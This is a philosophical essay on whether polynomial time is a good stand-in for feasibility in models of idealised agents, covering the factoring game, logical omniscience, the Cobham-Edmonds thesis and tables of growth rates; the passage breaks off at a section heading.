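# Polynomial time as a stand-in for feasibility in models of ideal agents

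## Idealised agents and the cost of computing

Decision theorists, game theorists and logicians often study ideal agents, which are reasoners, players or traders who make the best possible use of what they know. Actual agents need time to work things out, and research on what Herbert Simon called "bounded rationality" tries to account for this. One common device allows an agent only strategies that a computer could carry out in polynomial time, meaning in at most c times n^k steps on an input of size n, for some fixed c and k. Many computer scientists treat polynomial time as the exact counterpart of the informal notion of feasibility, or what someone could carry out in practice. This device appears in game theory, the theory of choice, models of markets, and logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

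A small game shows why theorists want some such restriction. Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. In the original version, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, the number has n binary digits, and Bob receives 1 from Alice if he succeeds and pays her 1 if he fails. Game theorists normally define a strategy for the second player as a function that assigns a reply to each possible opening move. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so there is a function that takes each number to its prime factors. Bob always wins by playing it, which makes the game trivial on the standard analysis. In practice, Alice can pick a large number at random and win because Bob will be unable to factor it. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, call this "a puzzle in the theory of bounded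 rationality" and want a natural formulation of the game in which Alice wins if factoring really is hard.

In chess, too, optimal play always leads to the same result under the standard theory. A complete table of best moves exists as a mathematical object, but no player has it. In actual top-level play the result varies, and White wins roughly twice as often as Black, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues observe.

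Bob has all the information he needs, since Alice's number fixes the answer, but he lacks the time to compute it. A theory of ideal agents therefore has to specify which strategies count as available to him. Ben-Sasson and colleagues build their model on a set of "available" strategies, each with a cost, and let the modeller decide which strategies belong in the set.

### Logical omniscience

Formal theories of knowledge have the same problem. Epistemic logicians, who study rules for reasoning about what agents know, usually work with systems in which an agent who knows some premises also knows everything that follows from them. This property is called logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* shows how few assumptions produce it. Suppose that q follows logically from p, so that "if p then q" is a theorem. The agent knows this theorem because one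 rule of these systems makes every theorem known to the agent. A basic axiom states that an agent who knows both p and "if p then q" also knows q. An agent who knows p therefore knows q, however long the proof.

Jaakko Hintikka, who set out an early logic of knowledge in 1962, remarked that a real person may fail to see that p entails q. The computer scientist Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that one can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, or the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by subtracting 9 from 1600. The same people may get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, though the two answers have the same content. A logically omniscient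 Bob would know the factors as soon as he heard the number, because they follow from the rules of arithmetic.

Logicians have proposed several repairs. Some let the agent treat as possible certain "impossible worlds", which contain contradictions the agent has not noticed. Others separate implicit knowledge, which includes all the consequences of what the agent knows, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the agent to be aware of the statement in question. Either repair blocks the unwanted conclusion, but neither by itself measures how much work it takes to factor 1591, which requires computational complexity theory.

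### Steps, sizes and problems

An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, that someone can follow by rule, without ingenuity. Complexity theorists count its steps on a reference model, traditionally the deterministic Turing machine, an idealised device with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape divided into cells. The machine reads or changes one cell at a time and moves one cell at a time, and each such operation is a step. It is deterministic because its instructions never allow more than one next operation. The size of an input is the length of its written form, so the size of a number is how many digits it has. An algorithm may take more steps on one input than on another of the same size, so by convention its running time at size n is the worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size.

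Computer scientists usually compare running times in O-notation. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n0 such that f(n) ≤ c · g(n) for every n ≥ n0. Constant factors and small inputs therefore don't matter. For example, 5n^2 + 300 is O(n^2), but n^3/1000 is not, because it eventually overtakes every multiple of n^2. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is O(n^k) for some fixed k. A running time that grows faster than every polynomial, such as 2^n, is superpolynomial.

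In this literature, a problem is an infinite family of questions of the same form, such as "is x prime?" for every x. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. For example, someone who claims that x has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than y can supply the divisor, and a single long division confirms it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this kind of evidence a certificate. One can always search for a certificate by trying every candidate, but the number of candidates typically grows exponentially with the size of the input. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any problems that P does not. It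 remains open, although nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that NP does.

Factoring shows how wide the gaps can be. Euclid's algorithm checks whether two 400-digit numbers have a common factor in at most about 2,000 divisions. Trial division, which looks for a factor of one such number by testing every candidate up to its square root, may need about 10^200. Aaronson puts the fastest known method at roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-digit number, which is far below 2^n but still superpolynomial, and even that figure depends on unproved conjectures in number theory. By contrast, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes only about n^2 steps. Nobody has proved that a fast factoring algorithm is impossible, so the claim that Alice wins rests on an assumption, though it is well tested because much of the encryption on the internet depends on it.

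Aaronson uses these distinctions to explain the case of 1591. He suggests that knowing an answer often amounts to having an algorithm that answers a whole family of such questions in a reasonable time. There is a fast algorithm for checking products, but no one knows of one for finding factors. He acknowledges a difficulty with this proposal, which is that a single question belongs to many families. People find it hard to say whether a large number is composite, but trivial if they notice that it ends in 0, as 432,150 does.

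### Polynomial in what?

The convention of measuring input size in digits affects which tasks count as polynomial time. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian 2026) points out that the nth Fibonacci number is about 2^(0.69n), so its length grows in proportion to n. The input n has a number of digits, m, proportional to log n. Just writing down the answer therefore takes a number of steps exponential in m, although many people would call the task feasible because it requires only repeated addition. For n = 1,000,000, an input of seven digits, the answer has about 209,000 decimal digits. For a hundred-digit n, it has more than 10^98.

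Suppose we instead measure the running time against the value of n. The procedure makes about n additions on numbers whose length is at most proportional to n, so it takes on the order of n^2 steps. Its running time is therefore polynomial in n but exponential in the number of digits of n.

In the factoring game, trial division needs fewer than x divisions to factor x. If we measure the size of a number by its value, trial division therefore counts as polynomial, and Bob has a winning strategy again. A restriction to polynomial time is definite only once we specify what the time is polynomial in. Ladha and colleagues conclude more generally from the Fibonacci case that what counts as "feasible" depends on the context. Specialists in property testing, who design algorithms that inspect only a small part of a very large input, regard even reading the whole input as infeasible.

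### How much to idealise

The most permissive theory places no limit on the agent's computing, so any function counts as a strategy, whether or not an algorithm computes it. Such an agent could solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do. In fact, almost all functions on the whole numbers have no algorithm, because there are uncountably many such functions and only countably many algorithms.

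A stricter theory admits only computable strategies, those for which some algorithm always finishes. Fortnow and Santhanam note that economists have studied agents of this kind without considering how long the computation takes. Bob still beats Alice under this restriction, because trial division always finishes. The restriction also does little about logical omniscience. In 1956 Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. A machine can settle the matter by checking all 2^n strings of that length, so an agent limited only by computability has the answer, even though, as Aaronson remarks, with n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search was over.

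A polynomial-time limit rules out both trial division and the exhaustive search for proofs, but the agent can still check a proof that someone else supplies. Whether the agent could also find proofs efficiently depends on P versus NP, because Gödel's question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether Bob keeps his winning strategy depends on whether factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm. This is the right sort of dependence for the puzzle, but the lack of such an algorithm wouldn't be quite enough to secure Alice's win. A problem can be hard in the worst case because of a few rare inputs, and Alice has to be able to produce a hard number when she needs one. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore assume that factoring is hard on average over numbers that Alice can generate quickly.

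The polynomial-time limit also does not rule out perfect play in ordinary chess. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on the 8 × 8 board would take something like 10^60 steps, but that number is a constant, and every constant is a polynomial. The limit rules out perfect play only for chess generalised to an n × n board, for which complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

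### Describing agents and judging them

A theorist might adopt the restriction to describe actual agents or to say what rationality requires of them. A description should predict outcomes correctly, and the prediction that Alice wins is presumably correct. But Fortnow and Santhanam object that a model that simply excludes machines above a certain running time may fit what happens and yet only restate it. They prefer to penalise players for the time they use. People also fail at many polynomial-time tasks, such as multiplying two fifty-digit numbers in their heads, so a description based on the restriction greatly overstates what unaided people can compute.

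That failure is no objection to the restriction as a standard of rationality, since people can fall short of a standard. The issue is which failures count against an agent. Hintikka declined to call people inconsistent when they know the axioms of a theory but cannot state its distant consequences, because the charge suggests irrationality or dishonesty. He preferred to call the denial of such a consequence "indefensible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that this word places the fault in the proposition when it lies in the agent's cognitive capacities. Under a polynomial-time standard, Bob's failure to factor Alice's number is not a mistake if factoring is hard, but an error in long multiplication is.

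Not everyone will want a standard of rationality that allows for the difficulty of computing. Some computer scientists and game theorists deliberately study agents whose reasoning is limited only by logic, and they can say that Bob does fall short of ideal rationality. On this view, the difficulty of factoring excuses Bob but is no reason to change the ideal.

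## The thesis that feasible means polynomial time

Theorists who do want to limit their agents' computing still need a reason to draw the line at polynomial time. The usual reason is the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which says that the feasibly solvable problems are exactly the problems in P. This means both that nobody can solve a problem in practice if it has no polynomial-time algorithm, and that any problem with such an algorithm can feasibly be solved.

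A theorist of ideal agents uses these claims for different purposes. When she excludes all strategies slower than polynomial time, she relies on the claim that whatever is feasible is polynomial, because otherwise she may have excluded something that an actual player could use. When she treats the remaining strategies as ones that a player could carry out, she relies on the converse. Suppose someone found an algorithm that factors a number with n binary digits in n^1000 steps. A model with a polynomial-time limit would then predict that Bob beats Alice, although no actual Bob could run the algorithm even on a number with two binary digits, which would take 2^1000 steps.

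The claims also have separate histories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds first proposed in 1965 that a polynomial-time algorithm is enough to make a problem feasible. The idea that exponential time makes a problem intractable gained acceptance more gradually, as researchers in the 1960s and 1970s kept finding problems that they could solve by exhaustive search but not, as far as they could tell, in polynomial time. Even together, the two claims fall slightly short of the thesis, because they don't settle whether running times such as n^(log n), which grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n, are feasible.

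### What Cobham and Edmonds proposed

Cobham opened his paper, *The Intrinsic Computational Difficulty of Functions*, by asking whether it is harder to multiply than to add. Cook (1983), in a history of complexity theory, notes that Cobham stressed the word "intrinsic". Cobham wanted to measure the difficulty of a problem without reference to any particular machine. He observed that the familiar operations of arithmetic take time polynomial in the lengths of the numbers, and he suggested studying the class of all functions with this property. When he defined the class for different general kinds of machine, he wrote, "we seem always to end up with the same well-defined class of functions". *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the Computational Complexity weblog, quotes this passage. It also quotes Cobham's caution that, although his problem is comparable to the older one of defining what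 an algorithm can compute at all, "the physical aspects of the computation process are here of predominant concern".

Edmonds came to the subject through the practical problem of finding the largest matching in a graph. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them, and a matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. For example, pairing off as many people as possible, given a list of who is willing to work with whom, means finding the largest matching. Trying every set of edges takes exponential time. Edmonds's *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* gave an algorithm that takes at most about n^4 steps on a graph with n vertices.

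Mathematicians at the time could have asked why Edmonds's algorithm was a result at all, since exhaustive search already solves the problem in finitely many steps. He therefore included a section titled "Digression" to explain what he meant by an efficient algorithm, which he preferred to call a "good" one. He distinguished algorithms whose difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the graph from those whose difficulty grows "only algebraically", meaning polynomially. In practice, he wrote, this difference is "often more crucial than the difference between finite and non-finite".

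He offered the rate of growth as one criterion among other equally valuable ones, not as a definition of feasibility. He called it rough because there is a limit to the size of any problem that people would ever consider. He also thought it would be unfortunate if "any rigid criterion" held back useful algorithms that failed to meet it. His example was the simplex method for linear programming, which was already important although nobody knew its order of growth. He wanted to use the criterion to turn the search for good algorithms into definite mathematical conjectures.

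Ladha and colleagues note that neither man said feasible computation must be P or committed himself to time as the only resource that counts. The problems they suspected of being infeasible have also turned out to be easier than they feared. Cobham's example was testing whether a number is prime, for which Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time algorithm in 2004. Edmonds mentioned the problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. László Babai's 2016 algorithm solves it in quasi-polynomial time, meaning at most 2^((log n)^i) steps for some fixed i. This family of bounds includes n^(log n).

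Later writers turned the suggestion into a thesis and supplied most of the arguments for it.

### Growth and physical limits

The most familiar argument compares rates of growth. Suppose a computer can carry out T steps in the time available. A procedure that takes 2^n steps can handle inputs up to size log2 T, and one that takes n^k steps can handle inputs up to size T^(1/k). Doubling the computer's speed raises the limit for the 2^n procedure by 1, since log2(2T) = 1 + log2 T. It multiplies the limit for the n^k procedure by 2^(1/k), which is about 1.41 for k = 2 and 1.26 for k = 3.

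Better engineering therefore does very little for an exponential procedure. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in its history. With 10^120 steps, a 2^n procedure can handle inputs up to size n = 398, and doubling the number of steps raises that limit only to 399. An n^3 procedure can handle inputs up to size n = 10^40 in the same 10^120 steps.

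To get from these figures to the thesis, we need a premise about feasibility, roughly that every doubling of hardware speed should multiply the largest problem size a feasible procedure can handle by at least some fixed c > 1. This premise does imply polynomial time, since the running time is then at most proportional to n^(1/log2 c). But the ordinary notion of being able to carry something out doesn't include this requirement. A person with one computer and one week wants to know which computations will finish by the end of the week.

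The comparison also favours polynomials only when the exponent is small relative to the length of the input. Doubling the speed lets an n^k procedure handle inputs about 0.69n/k symbols longer, while the exponential procedure gains 1 symbol. The polynomial procedure therefore gains more only if n is larger than about 1.44k. With k = 1000, that requires inputs of more than about 1,440 symbols, and nobody will ever run an n^1000 procedure on inputs that long.

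Lloyd's bound doesn't help to place the line either. It is a fixed number, so it limits polynomial procedures too, and it limits some of them more tightly than some superpolynomial ones. Within 10^120 steps, a procedure that takes n^(log2 n) steps can handle inputs of about a million symbols, roughly as many as an n^20 procedure can, while an n^100 procedure reaches only 15 symbols. The argument from growth gives a good reason to avoid 2^n where possible, but it doesn't show that feasibility ends exactly where polynomial time does.

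A computation can also run out of memory or energy, so the choice to bound time needs a reason. Ladha and colleagues suggest that a feasible computation should be feasible in every resource, and that time is a fair proxy for the rest. A Turing machine takes a step to write on each new cell of its tape, and it can take further steps without using new cells, so its memory use never grows faster than its running time.

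### Independence from the machine

Cobham's observation about machines supports a different argument, that what counts as feasible should not depend on the choice of machine. A Turing machine with several tapes can check whether a word of n letters is a palindrome in about n steps, but a machine with a single tape needs about n^2. If "feasible" meant "solvable in linear time", changing machines would make a feasible problem infeasible. But a problem solvable in polynomial time on a multi-tape machine is also solvable in polynomial time on a single-tape machine, which can simulate T steps of the multi-tape machine in about T^2 steps. The random-access machine, an idealised computer that can jump directly to any memory location, is faster still, but a multi-tape Turing machine can simulate T of its steps in about T^3. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the general claim the "invariance thesis":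 reasonable models of computation can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory.

Analog devices, which compute with continuous quantities such as the rotation of a disc, seem to fit the pattern. Ladha and colleagues cite a 1986 analysis by Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson, who assume that no device can respond to differences smaller than some fixed amount. Under this assumption, an analog machine that solved a problem that takes digital machines exponential time would have to use an exponential amount of some resource.

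One premise of the argument is that feasibility should not depend on the choice of machine. This is plausible, and it counts against identifying the feasible with linear or quadratic time. But P is not the only class that is independent of the machine. Squaring or cubing 2^n gives 2^(2n) or 2^(3n), which is still exponential, so exponential time is as machine-independent as P. The same is true of quasi-polynomial time.

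The argument also needs a list of the machines that count as reasonable. Some are easy to exclude, such as a machine that adds two numbers of any length in a single step, because real computers take longer to add longer numbers. For harder cases, the usual working rule is to call a machine reasonable if a deterministic Turing machine can simulate it with polynomial overhead. Ladha and colleagues admit that this rule assumes the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, so it cannot be part of an independent argument for the thesis.

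### Coins and quantum computers

Randomised computation is a hard case for the claim that every feasible problem is in P. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine able to toss coins can solve in polynomial time, with probability at least 2/3 of giving the right answer on every input. The exact figure of 2/3 is not important, because running the machine repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make the probability of error as small as one likes. For practical purposes, someone who can do this has solved the problem. So if BPP contains a problem that is not in P, the thesis implies that a problem people can solve by tossing coins is infeasible.

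Complexity theorists have changed their minds about whether randomness lets algorithms solve more problems in polynomial time. John Gill, who defined the class BPP in 1974, conjectured that it was larger than P, and primality testing soon looked like an example. Gary Miller had a deterministic polynomial-time test whose correctness depended on an unproved extension of the Riemann hypothesis, and Michael Rabin removed the assumption by adding randomness. Then in 1997 Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that P = BPP if certain problems solvable in exponential time require circuits of exponential size, an assumption most specialists find easy to believe. The deterministic primality test of 2004 removed the best-known example of a problem that seemed to need randomness. Most computer scientists now expect that P = BPP, although Ladha and colleagues say that they do so "through clenched teeth". Nobody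 has proved it, and the best general method known for removing randomness still takes exponential time.

Quantum computers pose a more serious challenge. In the 1990s Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do this on a classical computer. In the factoring game, Bob would beat Alice if he had a large enough quantum computer, so a theorist who assumed he could use only strategies computable by a polynomial-time Turing machine would predict the wrong winner.

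Some prominent computer scientists doubt that anyone can build such a quantum computer. Ladha and colleagues contrast two of them. Leonid Levin treats the invariance of polynomial time as a reason to expect that quantum computers will fail. Gil Kalai argues from physics that they will fail and takes this to confirm the invariance. Levin's inference is risky because the evidence for invariance came from classical machines, and a quantum computer could refute it.

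A defender of the thesis can revise it only slightly by keeping the polynomial bound and changing the machine. The feasible problems are then those that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This class, BQP, contains both P and BPP. *Favorite Theorems* suggests instead that randomised and quantum computation may show that "we cannot have a fixed notion of efficient computation". In either case, a model of agents has to specify a machine as well as a bound on its running time.

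### Combining procedures

Programmers build long procedures out of shorter ones, by running one on the output of another or calling one at each step of another. If the parts are feasible, it seems the whole should be feasible too. Quadratic time doesn't meet this condition. If f turns an input of n symbols into an output of n^2 symbols, and g takes time quadratic in the length of its input, then running g on the output of f takes about n^4 steps.

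Combining polynomial-time procedures yields polynomial-time procedures, because sums, products and compositions of polynomials are polynomials. Ladha and colleagues cite a sharper result, that the functions computable in polynomial time form the smallest class that contains the quadratic-time functions and is closed under such combinations. So if quadratic time is feasible and feasible procedures combine into feasible procedures, then everything computable in polynomial time is feasible. This argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the exponents, is the most direct one for the half of the thesis on which polynomial time is sufficient for feasibility.

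The premise about combination is true of one combination but false of many. Suppose a quadratic-time procedure squares the length of its input, and we repeatedly apply it to its own output. After m applications, an input of length n has grown to length n^(2^m). Nobody would object to the first or second application. But if we start with two symbols, the ninth must write out 2^512 symbols, or about 10^154, which is well beyond Lloyd's estimate for the universe. So combining a feasible procedure with itself a few times can produce an infeasible one. If the number of applications can grow with the input, the combined procedure doesn't even run in polynomial time.

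Closure is a reason to reject exponential time, since applying one exponential-time procedure to the output of another can take 2^(2^n) steps. But quasi-polynomial time is closed under all the combinations above, so machine independence and closure together leave at least two candidates.

Cobham characterized the polynomial-time functions without mentioning a machine, but his definition still builds in polynomial bounds. He began with a few simple functions and allowed new ones to be built by composition and by recursion on digits. Such a recursion computes f of a binary number from f of the same number without its last digit, so the number of rounds equals the number of digits, not the much larger value of the number. He also required each result to stay below some function already in the class. Without this requirement, a function could double the length of its result in every round, and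 the length would grow exponentially. The functions that can be built under these rules are exactly the polynomial-time functions. The polynomial bounds on length come from one of the simple functions he started with, which is included for that purpose.

Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook removed the explicit bounds in 1992. They separated a function's arguments into two kinds. The result of a recursion could be used as data in later steps, but could not control how many rounds a later recursion takes. Ladha and colleagues read this as meaning that a procedure is infeasible if it keeps enlarging its own instructions to continue. Bellantoni and Cook's rule is more natural than a bound on length, and it excludes exponential growth. But it does not limit how many times one may compose functions, so n^1000 remains in the class.

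### What experience suggests

Defenders of the thesis often say that high exponents matter little because they rarely come up, and that problems of independent interest tend to have algorithms with low exponents once they have polynomial algorithms at all. Ladha and colleagues support this with several histories, of which linear programming is the most instructive.

Linear programming is the problem of maximizing some quantity, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits on materials, labour and so on, where all the relationships are linear. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, takes about 2^n steps in the worst case, where n is the number of unknowns. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method showed that the problem is in P, with a bound proportional to n^4 · L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the problem down. Ladha and colleagues date this method to 1987, but the paper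 they cite for it appeared in 1980. Their date would put it after Narendra Karmarkar's interior point method, which improved on it in 1984 by lowering the exponent of n from 4 to 3.5. Pravin Vaidya lowered the exponent to 3 in 1987 and to 2.5 in 1989, and it is now about 2.38. Ignoring L, Khachiyan's bound is about three million times the current one when n = 10,000.

The running time for matching on graphs with many edges also fell, from Edmonds's n^4 to n^3 and then, by 1980, to n^2.5. For factoring polynomials, Ladha and colleagues report a fall from about n^8 in 1982 to n^6 two years later and around n^3 now. They infer that the hard part is getting from exhaustive search to any polynomial algorithm, because this takes a new mathematical idea, and that improving that algorithm afterwards is comparatively easy.

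The pattern is real, but linear programming is an awkward example of it. People were solving linear programs in practice long before 1980, because the simplex method is fast on the instances they meet, whatever its worst case. Khachiyan's polynomial-time algorithm came more than thirty years after linear programming became feasible, and it did not make the problem any more feasible because it was too slow for practical use.

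There is also a selection effect, because the sample contains only problems for which somebody found a polynomial algorithm and thought it worth improving. People may be bad at finding algorithms whose best exponent is 50. High-degree problems certainly exist, since the time hierarchy theorem shows that for every k, some problem in P takes at least about n^k steps on any machine. Ladha and colleagues reply that the proof constructs artificial problems that serve no other purpose, but acknowledge that their own argument is empirical and describes "a social phenomenon". Even a low exponent may be too high for large inputs. One commenter on *Favorite Theorems* calculates that an n^4 algorithm would take a 2005 desktop computer about a year on an input of size 10,000.

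The Stanford Encyclopedia presents a broader version of the argument from experience. When people can solve all the instances of a problem that they care about, it is typically because they have found a polynomial-time algorithm, and when they cannot, they typically have not found one. This correlation supports both halves of the thesis, though there are exceptions, such as linear programming before 1980. According to the entry, the thesis is also less well established than Church's thesis, the corresponding claim about what algorithms can compute at all. A central reason is that P versus NP remains open. If P equals NP, the thesis would class as feasible a great many problems that nobody can now solve at any useful size, even if the running times of the algorithms had enormous exponents.

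### One procedure for all sizes

A problem is in P only if a single polynomial-time algorithm solves it for inputs of every size. A weaker requirement would allow a separate device for each size. Engineers already build such devices, and a circuit for adding 32-bit numbers is acceptable even though it cannot add 40-bit ones. A family of circuits has one circuit for each input length, and we could call a problem feasible if it is solved by a family whose circuits grow only polynomially in size with the input length.

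This definition includes problems that no algorithm can solve. Number all computer programs, and consider the problem of deciding, for an input consisting of n ones, whether program n ever stops. There is only one such input of each length, so the circuit for length n only has to give a fixed yes or no. Every circuit is tiny, but no algorithm can compute which answer to build into each one, since that would solve the halting problem. Ladha and colleagues argue that circuit families can solve uncountably many problems, which is more than there are algorithms. Since whatever is feasible must at least be computable, they conclude that feasibility requires one procedure for all input sizes. If we also require a fixed polynomial-time algorithm to produce the circuits, the definition gives P again.

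The argument succeeds against unrestricted families of circuits, but it doesn't favor any particular bound on running time, because a single procedure that takes 2^n steps is just as uniform as one that takes n^2. The argument also has no force where there is a largest input that anyone cares about. A finite table of all the answers then counts as a single algorithm, and if it is infeasible, the reason is the work of filling it in.

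### Why not a fixed limit?

All these arguments concern how running time grows, although Edmonds had already noted that problem size is limited in practice. It might seem more honest to call a computation feasible if it takes at most some fixed number of steps, say 10^30.

Philosophers of mathematics know a version of this proposal as strict finitism. A strict finitist accepts only those numbers that people can represent in practice, and so may deny that there is any such number as 10^(10^10). In 1975 Michael Dummett raised a difficulty for this view, which he called Wang's paradox. Zero is small enough to write down. If n is small enough to write down, then so is n + 1. It follows that every number is small enough to write down, which is false. This is the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. A strict finitist who rejects the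 second premise has to say that some number has no successor, and so has to give up ordinary arithmetic. A sharp limit of 10^30 steps avoids the contradiction, but nothing about feasibility explains why a computation of 10^30 steps should be possible and one of 10^30 + 1 steps impossible. The right limit would also change with each new generation of computers.

In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) defend feasibilism, a position between strict finitism and unlimited computation. They start from Dummett's argument that we learn the meaning of mathematical statements by being trained to carry out constructions, so meaning has to depend on constructions "which we are capable of effecting". Dummett worried that this supports strict finitism if "capable" means capable in practice. Gorbow and Linnebo reply that the limit should be relative to the task. Training takes longer for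 more complex things, so the limit on what we can do "in practice" should scale with the size of the input. They count a construction as legitimate if someone could carry it out in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.

Wang's paradox then does no harm. Adding 1 to a number takes time proportional to its length, so every number has a successor and the feasibilist never has to say which numbers are small. But a feasibilist cannot assume that 2^n exists whenever n does, because just writing out 2^n, like writing out the nth Fibonacci number, takes exponentially many steps in the length of n. Gorbow and Linnebo show that a formal theory of arithmetic due to Sam Buss, with a restricted form of induction, has exactly the strength the position requires.

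This is a good answer to Dummett's worry, but it is weaker as an argument for polynomial time. Exponential bounds and bounds of the form n^(log n) also scale with the input. Gorbow and Linnebo choose polynomials because computer scientists already do, which is reasonable but adds no independent support. A sorites also remains, because the same reasoning applies to the exponent. A running time of n is feasible, and if n^k is feasible then surely n^(k+1) is, so n^1000 is feasible. The strict finitist has to stop this series somewhere. The feasibilist can accept its conclusion without inconsistency, but only because "feasible" no longer means that anyone could finish the computation.

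### The thesis as an explication

The thesis may have been meant as an explication of "feasible" rather than a statement of its exact meaning. Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes. An explication should stay close to ordinary usage, but it may depart from it for the sake of exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ladha and colleagues defend the Cobham-Edmonds thesis in these terms. They cite Yuri Gurevich and Walter Dean as having raised doubts that all and only polynomial-time procedures are feasible. They also think that the usual arguments show only that P is a plausible choice, so they look for better arguments, modeled on those that persuaded people of Church's thesis.

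The most important of these is Alan Turing's. He imagined a person calculating with pen and paper according to fixed rules. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can see only a limited area of the page at once, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. By simplifying this picture step by step, Turing arrived at his machine. Ladha and colleagues repeat the argument for a person who has only a feasible amount of paper and can take only a feasible number of steps. The result is a Turing machine with a feasible limit on its running time. They concede that the argument doesn't show that this limit is polynomial.

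Their second attempt adapts the work of Turing's student Robin Gandy, who analysed machines instead of people. Gandy assumed that a region of space can hold only a limited number of distinguishable parts and that signals travel at a finite speed. Ladha and colleagues consider a device that occupies at most f(n) units of space and runs for at most f(n) steps, and show that a Turing machine can simulate it in about f(n)^2 steps. To conclude that the simulation is feasible, they have to assume that f(n)^2 is feasible whenever f(n) is, which they admit they cannot justify. This assumption is another form of the premise about combining procedures. Repeated squaring turns n into n^2, n^4, n^8 and so on, so anyone who accepts the assumption without restriction has accepted polynomials of every degree as feasible.

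The third attempt follows Saul Kripke, who argued for Church's thesis by treating computation as a kind of deduction. The feasible version of his argument needs an account of feasible mathematical reasoning. The leading candidate is Cook's 1975 formal theory PV, whose functions are exactly the polynomial-time ones. But the existing arguments that PV captures feasible reasoning assume that feasible means polynomial. Without that assumption, other formal theories fit feasible reasoning about as well.

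Ladha and colleagues argue that this gap is not an accident. Suppose somebody showed, as convincingly as Turing, that feasible computation is exactly P. The same reasoning, applied to a person with a coin, ought to show that feasible randomised computation is exactly BPP. The two informal notions would then coincide if and only if P = BPP. They infer that an argument precise enough to single out P would also have to settle whether P = BPP, and that we should not expect philosophy to do this.

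The last inference seems too strong. We can be sure that two exact concepts capture two informal ones without knowing whether the exact concepts apply to the same things. Everyone agrees on the definitions of P and BPP, but no one knows whether the classes are equal. A successful explication could therefore leave the informal question, whether coin flips ever make an infeasible problem feasible, as open as the mathematical one. The concession itself is better supported than this explanation of it, since none of the three attempts derives a polynomial bound without assuming it or something close to it.

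They suggest some alternatives in their open problems. One is to divide problems into feasible, semi-feasible and intractable, with quasi-polynomial time perhaps in the middle. Another, from work by Nguyen and Kreinovich in 1995, is to assign degrees of feasibility according to how fast the running time grows, so that polynomials of high degree count as infeasible. These proposals follow ordinary usage more closely than P does, but they are less simple. On Carnap's view there need not be a single right choice, because the value of an explication depends on what it is for. A complexity theorist who wants to classify problems without regard to machine details has excellent reasons to use P. A theorist of ideal agents can borrow the definition, but would need further reasons to say that her agents lack strategies that take more than polynomial time because nobody could carry them out.

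## Polynomial procedures nobody can run and slower ones people do run

The definition of polynomial time leaves out constant factors, the size of the exponent, how rare the worst inputs are, and which input sizes occur in practice. As a result, some polynomial-time procedures are useless and some slower ones are used every day.

Suppose someone can run at most 10^27 steps, about as many as a supercomputer performing 10^18 steps a second would complete in 32 years. The table gives the largest input that each of six procedures can handle within this limit, and within a limit a thousand times larger, assuming each formula gives the exact number of steps.

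| Steps on an input of size n | Polynomial? | Largest n with 10^27 steps | Largest n with 10^30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | yes | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| n^10 | yes | 501 | 1,000 |
| n^100 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| n^(log2 n) | no | 709 | 1,011 |
| 2^n | no | 89 | 99 |
| 1.01^n | no | 6,248 | 6,942 |

The n^100 procedure cannot finish even on an input of two symbols, because it would need 2^100 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The 2^n procedure takes 4 steps on the same input and remains the faster of the two until n is about 996, when both take nearly 10^300 steps.

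The n^(log2 n) procedure takes fewer steps than the n^10 procedure for every n from 2 to 1,023, because log2 n is less than 10 in that range. At n = 1,024 both take 2^100 steps, more than a thousand times the smaller budget of 10^27 steps. Someone with that budget therefore never has a reason to use the polynomial procedure.

Growth rates are a better guide to the choice between 1.01^n and n^3. The exponential procedure takes fewer steps from n = 2 to about 2,340, but at that point both procedures take only about 10^10 steps. For most input lengths within the budget, the polynomial procedure is far better, and the longest input it can handle is about 160,000 times as long as the exponential procedure's. The larger budget multiplies the polynomial procedure's maximum input length by ten but adds only 694 symbols to the exponential procedure's.

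### Graph minors

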